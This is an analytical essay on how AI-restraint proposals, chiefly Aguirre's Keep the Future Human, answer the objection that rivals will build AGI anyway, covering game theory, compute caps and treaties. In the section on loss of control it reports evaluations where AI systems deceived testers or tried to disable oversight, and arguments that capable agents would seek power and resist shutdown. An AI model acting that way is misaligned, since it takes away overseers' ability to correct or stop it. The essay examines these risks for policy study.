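# How proposals for AI restraint answer the objection that rivals will build autonomous AI anyway

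## The objection and the terms needed to discuss it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds top human experts at essentially all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all of them. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies are trying to build AGI, and several of their leaders expect to succeed within a few years. Some researchers and campaign groups want governments to stop this work before it succeeds and steer the industry towards AI that people can control. The usual objection is that if one country holds back, a rival will build AGI anyway. Most people have the United States and China in mind.

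The proposals would forbid only some kinds of advanced AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) treats AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, wide generality and high intelligence. Autonomy is the degree to which a system carries out many-step tasks and acts in the world without human direction. Tool AI stays under human control because it lacks at least one of high autonomy, wide generality and superhuman capability, or because its makers have reliably limited its autonomy. A program that beats every human at Go is superhuman but narrow. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject and leaves any action to its user is general but not very autonomous.

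These distinctions are matters of degree, and they are shifting. In early 2025, Aguirre described general-purpose systems as mostly assistants but noted that the companies had turned their efforts to agents, meaning systems that take actions themselves. Definitions of AGI also vary. OpenAI's public definition requires a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, which is a lower bar than matching the best experts at everything.

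### Three forms of the objection

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge presented an early version of the objection at a NASA-sponsored symposium in *Technological Singularity* (1993), three decades before anyone drafted a treaty on AI restraint. He argued that work towards superhuman machines would continue even if every government understood and feared the danger, because advances in automation bring such economic and military advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He applied the same reasoning to machines with built-in limits, which is the objection to tool AI in particular. Rules strict enough to be effective would leave a machine clearly less able than its unrestricted competitors, so competition would favour the dangerous kind.

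Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, restated the objection in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He called stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if every company in the democracies stopped, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He saw no way to persuade them to stop, given the technology's value and the lack of any means of enforcement.

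Critics who argue this way usually make one or more of three claims, and an answer to one may not answer the others.

A country that holds back alone loses its lead. Aguirre rejects the conclusion but describes the fear behind it. He writes that military and intelligence officials suspect the first country to reach AGI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals. He gives only his own word for what officials say in private, but he also cites a public recommendation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that President Trump has said "whoever wins AI wins". Companies reason the same way about one another. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes an Anthropic report in which a laboratory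 that paused alone would fall behind technically and commercially without making the world much safer.

The obvious remedy is for everyone to pause together, but critics' second claim is that nobody can check such an agreement. Verification means the methods one party uses to confirm that another is keeping its word. According to Fudan University's account, the Anthropic report makes any pause conditional on effective verification and on leading laboratories in several countries stopping under the same terms. Verification is difficult because much of the forbidden work consists of calculations run in buildings also used for permitted work. Amodei's related complaint is about enforcement, which is a separate problem because a state may catch a rival cheating and still have no way to make it stop.

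Even if inspection worked perfectly among an agreement's members, critics could still say that a few defectors (members that break the agreement) or non-parties (those that never joined) would be enough to defeat it. This claim depends on how hard AGI is to build. Amodei thinks the recipe is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from the right combination of data and raw computation, and that if one company abstains, others will build AGI nearly as fast. If he is right, even an agreement that nearly everyone joined would delay AGI only briefly.

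Amodei's essay also contains the main qualification to the objection. Even if the method for building powerful AI is simple, it requires computation on a scale that is expensive and hard to hide. Amodei proposed to slow autocracies for a few years by denying them chips and the machines that make chips, so that democracies could use some of the resulting lead to proceed more cautiously. By September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he was asking the industry to slow its capability gains, with chip denial still in the plan. Beijing dismissed the plan, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. So Amodei, who put the objection most forcefully in January, thinks control over hardware leaves some room for restraint, though how much depends on computing.

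### Compute and the chips that supply it

"Compute" means the computation used to train or run an AI system, and the hardware that supplies it. In training, a program repeatedly adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the network they define performs well. Inference is running the finished network to produce outputs. The distinction matters to any ban because training a leading model takes an enormous, concentrated effort, while anyone with a copy of the weights can run it with far less.

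Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers, and computing speed is measured in FLOP/s. Aguirre estimated that training the leading models of early 2025 took about 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, and that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10^25. Hardware capacity is often expressed in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. The precision has to be specified because the same hardware can be ten or more times faster at one precision than at another. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a single H100 would take about 630 years to train GPT-4. Ten thousand H100s would take 23 days at full speed, or about two months at the fraction of full speed that real training runs achieve.

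Inference can also take a lot of compute, which a limit on training alone would not cover. Newer systems, such as OpenAI's o3, work through a problem at length before answering. Aguirre estimated that o3 spent 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each question of a puzzle test that people answer in a minute or so. One H100 would need between twelve days and four months to do that much computation for a single puzzle.

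Few firms can make the chips. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the leading ones but owns no factories. It relies on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which fabricates them mainly in Taiwan. TSMC prints the finest circuit patterns with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which passes data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory. Each of these stages is a chokepoint, meaning that so few firms or states control it that they can deny it to others. Much of Aguirre's case for enforceable limits rests on this concentration. In testimony for Anthropic to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant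 controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In an essay on the US–China contest up to 2028, Anthropic says democracies have a substantial lead in compute. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and so has a commercial interest in restricting their access to chips, but Aguirre, who wants nobody to win the race, relies on the same fact about the supply chain.

### A two-country game

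A simple model shows where the objection is strong. Two countries each decide once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race to AGI or hold back. The payoffs are illustrative. If both hold back, they benefit from tool AI and each gets 6. Winning the race is worth 10 and losing it is worth 0, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. If either country builds AGI, there is a probability p of a catastrophe that subtracts 100 from each country's payoff.

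Each cell gives the expected payoff to the country choosing the row. A country that races against a restrained rival gets 10 with probability 1 − p and −100 with probability p, so its expected payoff is 10 − 110p. The other entries follow in the same way.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 6 | −100p |
| **Race** | 10 − 110p | 5 − 105p |

In the left-hand column, where the rival holds back, racing beats restraint only if 10 − 110p is greater than 6, which means p is below about 3.6%. Below that figure, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At p = 2%, both race and get 2.9 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had held back.

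Above 3.6%, the temptation to race against a restrained rival disappears. At p = 10%, racing alone yields −1 against 6 for restraint, so a country that trusts its rival has no reason to build. In the right-hand column, where the rival races, racing is better by 5 − 5p, which is positive for any p below 100%. At 10%, the country that holds back gets −10 and the country that joins the race gets −5.5. It faces the same risk of catastrophe either way and may as well have a chance of winning. So there are two stable outcomes, everyone restrained or everyone racing, and believing in the danger is not enough to reach the good one, because each side must also be assured that the other will hold back.

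Restraint is the better choice for a country that puts the chance of its rival holding back above 5(1 − p)/(1 + 105p). This threshold is 76% if p is 5%, 39% if p is 10%, and 18% if p is 20%. As the danger grows, a country needs less confidence that its rival will hold back, but it will still race if it is certain that its rival is racing.

Changing the assumptions can shift these results substantially in either direction. Governments may regard losing as much worse than 0. Amodei writes of democracies being subjugated, and if losing is worth −50, the assurance required at p = 10% rises from 39% to 79%. The two sides may also disagree about p. A government that puts p at 1% will race regardless, and a rival that knows this will race too, even if it puts p at 20%. This seems to me the most awkward case for advocates of restraint, because persuading only one government accomplishes so little.

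On the other hand, the game assumes that one builder is as dangerous as two. If haste makes accidents more likely, a second entrant raises the risk, p. At p = 10%, a country whose entry would add more than about 4.3 percentage points does better by staying out, even if its rival is racing. The model also makes the choice final, whereas a real country could hold back, watch, and resume if it saw its rival building. And it has only two players, so it cannot represent a small actor that stays outside an agreement and builds while the large powers restrain each other.

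### Five kinds of answer

Advocates of restraint can try to change what states think they would gain from winning. If the winner could not control what it had built, the prize would be worth 0, not 10. Holding back would then be better than racing at any p if the rival also held back. If the rival raced, the two choices would have the same payoff unless joining the race added to the danger.

Proposals for restraint can remove a country's means of building autonomous AI by denying it chips. A country without enough chips cannot race, whatever it intends, so its rival no longer has to guess at its intentions. But if only one side is denied chips, the other can still build, and whether it holds back depends on how dangerous it thinks building is.

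When both sides put p above 3.6% but distrust each other, the natural remedy is to check compliance, which assures each side that the other is holding back. Below 3.6%, checking compliance accomplishes nothing by itself, because a country certain of its rival's restraint would take the opportunity to win.

Other proposals would reward joining, for instance with trade or a share in the benefits of tool AI. Raising the value of mutual restraint from 6 to 8 halves the threshold, to about 1.8%. A reward that requires both rivals to join gives neither a reason to hold back if the other races.

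The remaining answer is to punish any country that builds, through sanctions or sabotage. A penalty of more than 5 would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did, even if p were very low. But someone would have to detect the project in time and be willing to risk retaliation.

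## Keep the Future Human: the case that no country can win the race

Aguirre wrote *Keep the Future Human* to challenge the reason for racing to AGI. He expects AGI to absorb power instead of granting it, whereas governments that want to reach it first assume that it would obey them and make them stronger. If he is right, a country that holds back gives up no lasting advantage, because its rival could not keep one either. Aguirre is a co-founder and the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, but he published the essay as his own opinion, not the institute's official position.

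### The argument in steps

According to Aguirre, a race to AGI can end in only four ways. The racers may stop, by agreement or because someone forces them to. One may win and then stop the rest. They may wreck one another's ability to continue. Or several may keep racing and reach superintelligence at about the same time.

The first country to build obedient AGI would still have to stop its rivals, or they would soon have AGI too. It might use new weapons or cyberattacks, but Aguirre expects either to lead to war. He doesn't take seriously the idea that it could persuade the others to give up or buy them out. A government that saw a rival about to succeed would expect to lose power, so it would try to steal the technology or destroy it. It might start by sabotaging training runs or attacking chip factories, and Aguirre thinks that with stakes this high, the conflict would probably end in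 catastrophic war.

The core of the case fits in five lines:

1. AGI will either escape its builder's control or remain under it.
2. If it escapes, it threatens every country, including the builder.
3. If it remains under control, it threatens every rival that is slower to build its own.
4. Either way, other countries have reason to attack the project, and some of them have nuclear weapons.
5. So no country can expect to gain lasting power by building AGI.

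Line 3 applies even if control turns out to be easy, which makes the argument harder to rebut than a warning about rogue machines alone. But line 5 does not follow from line 4, because a government can have a reason to attack and still not do it. The United States had strong reasons to stop the Soviet Union from getting the atomic bomb, and for four years was the only country that had one, but it did not attack. It did strike Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them. Either government might expect its rivals to spy and sabotage but not go to war, and might judge that it could reach AGI anyway.

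Aguirre answers that rivals would see AGI as a threat to their existence and would take risks that they would not take over an ordinary weapon. They would be just as frightened if they mistakenly believed that someone had controllable and decisive AGI. That is plausible, but it is a guess about how frightened governments behave, and there is no clear case of one nuclear power going to war to stop another's weapons programme.

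### Why he expects AGI to escape control

The claim that AGI would escape control matters more, because it gives the builder itself a reason to stop. Aguirre argues that training a system by rewarding what it does can teach it how people want it to behave without making it care about what they want. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no risk of shutdown, so he expects capable agents to seek power whatever their goals. He points to evaluations in which existing systems deceived their testers or tried to disable oversight. People could also lose control without any rebellion. If a chief executive's competitors follow an AI's excellent advice, the executive will have to follow such advice too, and the job will eventually consist mostly of approving what the AI recommends.

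He bases his argument that superintelligence can't be controlled on differences in speed and complexity. He compares the human owner to the head of a company in which everyone else works a hundred times faster. He also cites Ashby's law of requisite variety, from cybernetics, which he summarises as the rule that a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the controlled system has degrees of freedom. He concludes that the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact", but adds in a note that the formal results have not been vetted the way pure mathematics is.

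Ashby's law alone does not settle whether people can control autonomous AI, because an owner who only wants to be able to switch a machine off does not have to match everything it can do. Switching it off becomes difficult when the machine works to keep people away from the switch. Aguirre develops this point in a later paper, *Control Inversion*, which treats control as a contest against a faster and more strategic opponent. The paper defines meaningful control as the ability to understand a system, change its goals, bound its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

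These arguments apply mainly to superintelligence, and Aguirre is less certain about AGI. He calls perfectly obedient AGI conceivable, though nobody knows how to build it. He also allows that people could stop AGI from advancing to superintelligence, especially if AGI were fairly centralised and its owners felt no pressure to race. This is a large concession, because a government with a long lead could hope to be that kind of owner. Amodei's plan to win time by denying chips to autocracies rests on a similar hope. Aguirre's case against such a plan therefore has to depend on how rivals would react, since they would need to tolerate the lead for as long as it lasted.

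### Which systems he would restrict

Aguirre would put the heaviest restrictions on systems that are strong in all three of autonomy, generality and intelligence. He counts a system as strongly autonomous if it performs many-step tasks or consequential actions without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. A strongly general system has a wide scope, including tasks it wasn't trained to do. A strongly intelligent system matches human experts at the tasks it does best, and a general system must do so across a broad range of tasks. By these tests, GPT-4 was strong only in generality, while AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is strong only in intelligence.

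He sorts systems into five tiers:

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three (AGI) | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a bounded risk, and a permanent off-switch, among other requirements |
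| Above the caps on compute | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system's risks are acceptably low. Aguirre would ban any system above the compute caps until an international agreement lifted them. He would allow AGI below the caps only with guarantees that nobody can supply at present.

Some tool AI would still act by itself. For these systems, Aguirre wants a numerical estimate of the probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as in other safety-critical fields. The best reason would be a mathematical proof that the program has some property, such as that a person can always shut it down. Researchers can currently write such proofs only for short programs and simple properties, but he hopes AI will help them prove more. He would also build larger systems from several components, none close to AGI, whose interactions people can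 monitor.

The boundary between tools and AGI is hard to maintain. In a note to the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre admits that pushing any one of AGI's defining properties very far tends to raise the others, and that an extremely capable general system may be easy to turn into an autonomous one. He suggests training models to be poor planners, or building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. A country with excellent tools could resume the race quickly if its rival broke an agreement, so restraint would be less risky. But each country would also know that the other's tools were close to AGI.

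### Liability for companies

Regulation is slow, so Aguirre would begin by making companies pay for harm. In most American cases, an injured person has to show that someone was at fault. Under his scheme, a company that built or ran a system strong in all three properties would be liable for the harm the system caused, even if the company was not at fault. American law already treats the transport of explosives and radioactive waste this way. Liability would also be joint and several, so everyone responsible for the system would be liable and would have to settle the shares among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

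A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability through one of several safe harbours. It could show that its system is weak (roughly below expert level at its intended tasks), narrow (restricted to a fixed and limited range of tasks), or passive (very little able to act or carry out complex tasks without people, even after modest modification). Systems that use little compute or have strong guarantees of safety and control would also qualify. An agency or an accredited auditor would have to approve the developer's safety case, though a developer relying on low compute would only need credible estimates. A self-driving car, for instance, is autonomous but narrow, so it would remain under existing rules and face no extra liability.

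Liability gives companies a reason to prefer tools, and it needs no treaty. It does little about foreign rivals, since an American court has no power over a Chinese laboratory without business or assets within its reach, let alone a foreign army. It is also weak against the largest harms, which no company could pay for. In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre concedes that liability is not the right way to prevent large-scale risks, and he would let judges order a halt to work that endangers the public. He wants licensing to take over as regulators become able to administer it.

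### A pause that Washington could lift

*How to not build AGI* also argues that the United States and China, at least, must each decide independently not to build superintelligence. Only then can a treaty assure each country that the other is keeping to that decision. Aguirre adds that nobody has a good record of preventing major powers from developing technology they strongly want. In an appendix, he gives an example of how governments could proceed without one country holding back alone for long.

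The American executive branch would first ask companies, on national security grounds, to stop any new training run that might exceed the cap. The request would cover companies based in the United States, doing business there or using chips manufactured there. (Read literally, that last group is small, because TSMC makes the leading chips mainly in Taiwan. Companies using chips designed in the United States would be a much larger group.) The executive branch would also urge other countries that host AI development to do the same, and warn them that it might lift the pause if they refused.

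Within about a year, the United States would require companies to register large training runs. It would also require chip makers to build in controls that make big clusters stop computing unless their permission is regularly renewed. It would then negotiate a treaty with China and any other country that makes advanced chips, and the members would create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. They would use export controls to restrict non-members' access to high-end hardware, while countries that joined could get technical help. In the final stage, the hardware would report directly to the agency, and the members would agree on limits with legal force in each country.

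This is a better answer to the objection than a simple American pause. The opening step would have required little sacrifice in March 2025, when no company had trained a system above the cap, and the warning gives other countries a reason to follow. But the order of the steps means Washington would have to decide whether others were complying before the system for checking compliance existed, so at first it would depend on its ordinary intelligence services. Aguirre sets no deadline for other countries to respond. A treaty among chip-making countries would also need Taiwan, which Beijing does not recognise as a state, and he does not explain how both would sign it.

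The warning is also hard to reconcile with the rest of his case. If AGI brings its builder no lasting power, the United States would gain nothing by resuming, and a rival who knew that Washington believed this could ignore the threat. The threat is credible only if Washington still thinks it might win, so a government that is merely worried about AGI could carry out this plan more convincingly than one that Aguirre had fully persuaded.

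### An Apollo project for national security

In *Engineering the future*, Aguirre argues that an American Manhattan Project for AGI would hardly speed up AGI's development, because companies are already investing as much as they can. He thinks the project would mainly inspire a Chinese programme, make agreements harder to reach and alarm other adversaries such as Russia.

"Keep the Future Human" proposes an "Apollo project" instead. The government would fund security features on AI chips, infrastructure to manage large-scale computing, and research on formal verification, so that engineers could prove whether a system has a feature such as an off-switch. A national programme would use AI to rewrite existing software in verifiably secure form. Another would apply AI to science through a partnership between the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes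 of Health.

Aguirre does not show that these tools would hold off a rival's autonomous system. Secure software would block many cyberattacks and chip controls would help enforce an agreement, but neither would do much against an opponent that designed weapons faster or planned better. His own account of how people lose control also weakens the case for these tools. In one example, a military commander facing an enemy with AI-enhanced command has to hand over decisions to AI to keep up, whereas tool AI is meant to keep those decisions with people. He also admits that any AI capability someone develops is likely to spread, and that robust defences against the resulting risks do not yet exist.

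He has a better answer if nobody can control AGI. He describes the contest between the United States and China as "a race to determine which nation superintelligence gets first". In that case, a second uncontrollable system at home would add to the danger without protecting anyone. But a country with only tool AI could be at a severe disadvantage against a rival that did control its AGI. The Apollo project therefore seems useful alongside an agreement or some other way of stopping the rival, but a poor substitute for either. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, goes further, saying that "game-changing" tool AI would strengthen American industry, science and defence and reinforce American leadership for generations, though this is easier to believe if nobody else has AGI.

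### Whether self-interest is enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a starker appeal to self-interest. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that nobody is close to making a superintelligence follow its operators' intent, and that building one would kill everyone. In their view, any leader who understood this would fear for their own life, and so would want to sign a treaty and help enforce it.

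Aguirre also offers a reason for restraint to governments that expect to keep control of AI, since he warns that rivals may attack them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue from the danger of the technology itself, which is a stronger motive, but only for those who accept that danger. They point out that even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders know that nobody wins a nuclear war. But North Korea did build the weapons, in defiance of international law. Building superintelligence is itself the dangerous act, so the example supports the critics just as much.

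The main difficulty, which Yudkowsky and Soares concede, is that a government might be reckless enough to build AI if it believed AI had a 95% chance of bringing it great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. (In the two-country game, a 5% risk was enough to favour restraint against a restrained rival, but only because the catastrophe was ten times as large as the prize.) They reply that the evidence does not support such odds. They may be right, but a government could still believe those odds and act on them.

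People can also take the danger seriously and still think it can be overcome. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a verified slowdown between the United States and China. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group envisions companies in several countries scaling up slowly and safely, perhaps over a decade, rather than halting permanently. If careful builders might succeed, superintelligence is worth winning, and governments will care who controls it. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Perry World House and RAND judged that the race between the leading AI powers was likely to intensify as AGI came closer. This is a forecast, not a survey of officials, but one would hardly expect it if governments were coming to see the race as suicidal.

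A government that fears its rival more than it fears AI is even harder to persuade. It may agree that AGI could escape control and still prefer that risk to living under the rival's AGI. If the rival is already building AGI, holding back does not remove the risk either.

Aguirre answers by pointing to the end of the Cold War. In his account, the superpowers realised that nuclear winter would make even an unanswered attack disastrous for the attacker, and major arms-reduction agreements followed. The comparison partly supports him, because the two sides could see a common danger without trusting each other's goodwill. But they were reducing arsenals they already had, and each kept enough weapons to destroy the other, whereas Aguirre is asking governments to give up something before they have it. Governments would also have to act on weaker evidence, because scientists in both countries could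 model how smoke would affect the climate, while no comparable model exists for losing control of AGI.

Another of his arguments suits a suspicious government better. If humanity loses control to AI, the Chinese Communist Party loses control of China, and the American government loses control of the United States. A ruling party that cares mainly about staying in power can accept that argument without caring about anyone else. He also argues that humanity would lose little by waiting, because people could still build AGI later, once they knew how to do it safely, and nearly everyone would share the benefits. This is persuasive for humanity as a whole, but a single country can wait safely only if its rivals wait too. He expects that changing officials' minds will take either an intense campaign of education or a serious disaster caused by AI.

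Yudkowsky and Soares argue that fear of a coalition could deter a government that doubts the danger of AI. If the United States, China, Russia and other powers believed that their survival was at stake, they could monitor compliance and make clear that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives. They would use military force as a last resort, for which Yudkowsky and Soares cite the American strike on Iran as a precedent. Such deterrence could work against a small or medium-sized state. It helps least if the unconvinced government is the United States or China, because no coalition could attack either without risking nuclear war.

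## Hard limits on training and inference compute

A government that agrees to restrain its AI development has to know exactly what it has promised not to do. Aguirre proposes limiting the computation that goes into AI, which inspectors can measure. A ban on AI that outperforms the best human experts would be less clear, because people disagree about how to test for that and developers cannot reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. Aguirre admits that a compute limit is "a somewhat blunt tool", since compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

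### Why count computation

Software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily, but AI chips are scarce physical goods that only a few firms can make. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Aguirre said that with a billion dollars and some time he could probably work out how to enrich uranium, but he could never develop an H100 chip.

Far more firms use the chips than make them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Aguirre writes that checking compliance would need the cooperation of only a handful of large companies, but this relies on chip makers building controls into the hardware. Inspecting every large owner of chips would take much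 more work.

Outsiders also struggle to measure compute because developers often keep their totals secret. Epoch AI has had to infer some models' training compute from their benchmark scores. That is reasonable for research, but it would not work for enforcing a cap, because a developer with better algorithms could get a high score with little compute.

### The caps in numbers

Aguirre would make developers report the compute used by any model above 10^25 FLOP of training or 10^18 FLOP/s of inference. They would start with good-faith quarterly estimates and eventually attach a cryptographically certified count to every output. He would prohibit systems above 10^27 FLOP of training or 10^20 FLOP/s of inference. To avoid strict liability on the basis of low compute, a developer would have to use no more than a tenth of each cap.

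Compute thresholds in law have been milder than hard limits. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes the thresholds in the European Union's AI Act and in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, as triggers that identify models for closer scrutiny. Under either, a developer who crossed the threshold took on more obligations but could continue.

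At 10^15 FLOP/s each, 100,000 H100s have a combined peak speed of 10^20 FLOP/s. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data. If they achieve 40% of their peak speed, or 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, they would need 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, about 290 days, to perform 10^27 FLOP. A company with 300,000 chips could do it in a little over three months. Developers have been training models for longer, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the progress in scaling since 2018 to this, but a model that takes ten months to train may be out of date when it is released.

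The effect of a compute limit also depends on the numerical precision at which operations are counted. Aguirre proposes to count 16-bit operations, but he equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 100 Nvidia B200 chips, which implies 10^16 FLOP/s per chip. A B200 comes close to that speed only at 4-bit precision, and is about four times slower at 16 bits. A treaty would therefore have to set conversion rates between precisions, as Aguirre recognises.

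In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or half the 10^27 FLOP cap. It also estimated that training compute for leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Grok 4 was released in July 2025, so at that rate a training run would have reached the cap by the end of that year. Either growth has slowed or a company has passed the cap without disclosing it. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether anyone will reach 10^27 FLOP before June 2027, and notes that exact figures are often proprietary.

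### What counts towards the total

Developers could easily evade a cap that covered only the final stages of training. The standard way to measure training compute is to add the compute used in pre-training, when a model learns from a huge body of data, to that used in post-training, which refines the model. Epoch AI notes that regulators often fail to count the compute spent on generating artificial training data, on the reward models that score a system's answers, and on training the system to reason.

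Aguirre's accounting rule is much wider. It counts every digital computation whose result could have changed a given output of an AI system, including running the model, training it and preparing its data. If another AI produced some of the data, that AI's training counts too, and so on back to the point where a person significantly changed the input. A computation counts unless there is a clear reason to think it had no effect.

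Some illustrative figures show how the rule works:

- **Fine-tuning** means training an existing model further for some purpose. If the original took 9 × 10^26 FLOP and fine-tuning takes another 2 × 10^26, the result counts as 1.1 × 10^27 and breaks the cap, although neither step did so alone.
- **Distillation** means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. A small model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train, with a teacher that took 8 × 10^26, counts as 8.01 × 10^26. A company therefore can't train a giant above the cap and legally sell a small copy of its abilities.
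- **Discarded trials** do not count if people chose which model to keep. A laboratory that trains ten models at 2 × 10^26 FLOP each and keeps one has spent 2 × 10^27 FLOP, but the surviving model counts as only 2 × 10^26.

The exemption for discarded trials leaves a gap, because researchers learn from failed runs and could use far more than 10^27 FLOP on them. If software chose which model to keep, all ten runs would count toward the limit, since a different result in any of them could have changed the choice. Companies would therefore have a strong incentive to get a person to approve every choice.

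The rule also becomes stricter as AI does more to build its successors. If one model writes the training code for the next, the compute used to train the first counts toward the second's total, so the count can only rise with each generation. Inspectors would have to decide how much of the code a human programmer must change before the count starts again. Another problem is that Aguirre's rule treats all uses of compute alike, although Epoch AI notes that some add much less to a model's capabilities than others.

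### The draft treaty of 2023

Proposals for a worldwide cap predate Aguirre's essay. Andrea Miotti (2023) drafted a full treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* while at the AI company Conjecture, borrowing from the agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons. Countries that joined would prohibit any civilian or military system above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21.

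The higher threshold was about a twentieth of the compute that went into GPT-4, which was already on the market. Because the ban covered possession and use as well as development, members would have had to withdraw GPT-4. Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher. (The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, has since drafted an agreement with thresholds far below his.)

Miotti expected better algorithms to let people build dangerous systems with less compute, so his draft treaty would have members meet in Geneva at least once a year to review its compute thresholds. The draft, which no government has adopted, would also ban human-level AI regardless of compute, but it includes no test for recognising such AI.

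### How fast a fixed cap weakens

Suppose better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year. After t years, a fixed cap allows as much as a cap g^t times higher would have allowed at the start. If g is 3, that is nine times higher after two years. The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and others on pre-training between 2012 and 2023, and estimates from 2025 are higher.

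Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single numerical scale. They then modelled capability as

C = k ln F + b,

where F is training compute, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained by a common recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. That is worth as much as multiplying compute by exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The result is very uncertain because k varies so much between families, and the plausible range runs from 1 to 50.

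The same model gives a rough estimate of a cap's effect. The capability of leading models rose by 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues estimate that with training compute held constant, it would still have risen by about 0.3 units a year, though the figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. A cap would thus remove a little under half of the yearly gain. The researchers also relate capability to the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long those tasks take humans. By their formula, a gain of 0.55 units multiplies that length by 7.6, and a gain of 0.3 units triples it.

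MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher estimates. It covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes post-training improvements, and tracks the least compute any model needed to reach each level of capability. The median improvement was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's own judgement was about 60-fold. The author expected about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone*, agreed that 3-fold a year was too low.

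This table shows how two years of progress would reduce a cap of 10^27 FLOP. The last column gives the number of H100s that could reach the reduced cap in 290 days at 40% of peak speed.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Gain after two years | Cap that would hold capability constant | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (Ho and others, 2024) | 9 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 11,000 |
| 6 (Ho and colleagues) | 36 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 2,800 |
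| 16 (MIRI, median) | 256 | 3.9 × 10^24 | 390 |
| 20 (MIRI, forecast) | 400 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 250 |
| 60 (MIRI, weighted average) | 3,600 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 28 |

MIRI measured catch-up progress, meaning how much less compute developers need over time to repeat what somebody has already done, so I would not read the bottom rows as forecasts for a cap. Catch-up progress is the right measure for a small defector copying a known system, but progress at the frontier, which determines when anyone reaches a new level, may be slower. Even so, Aguirre was worried about a much lower rate, below all the central estimates in the table. He cites a study in which the compute needed for image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year, and writes that if the same held for the most capable systems, a compute limit "would not be a useful one for very long".

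There is also evidence that a cap on compute might slow algorithmic progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for a 22,000-fold efficiency gain that earlier researchers had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed modern components from a small language model and found that those components explained less than a tenfold gain. Most of the gains they could reconstruct came from advances that help more as compute grows. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as an older design at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one.

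If future advances work the same way, a limit on scale would also limit what developers gain from new ideas. A small hidden cluster would benefit less from modern algorithms than the headline rates imply. But Gundlach and colleagues experimented on models with fewer than 30 million parameters and extrapolated from the results. They also studied progress only up to 2023, before reasoning models appeared.

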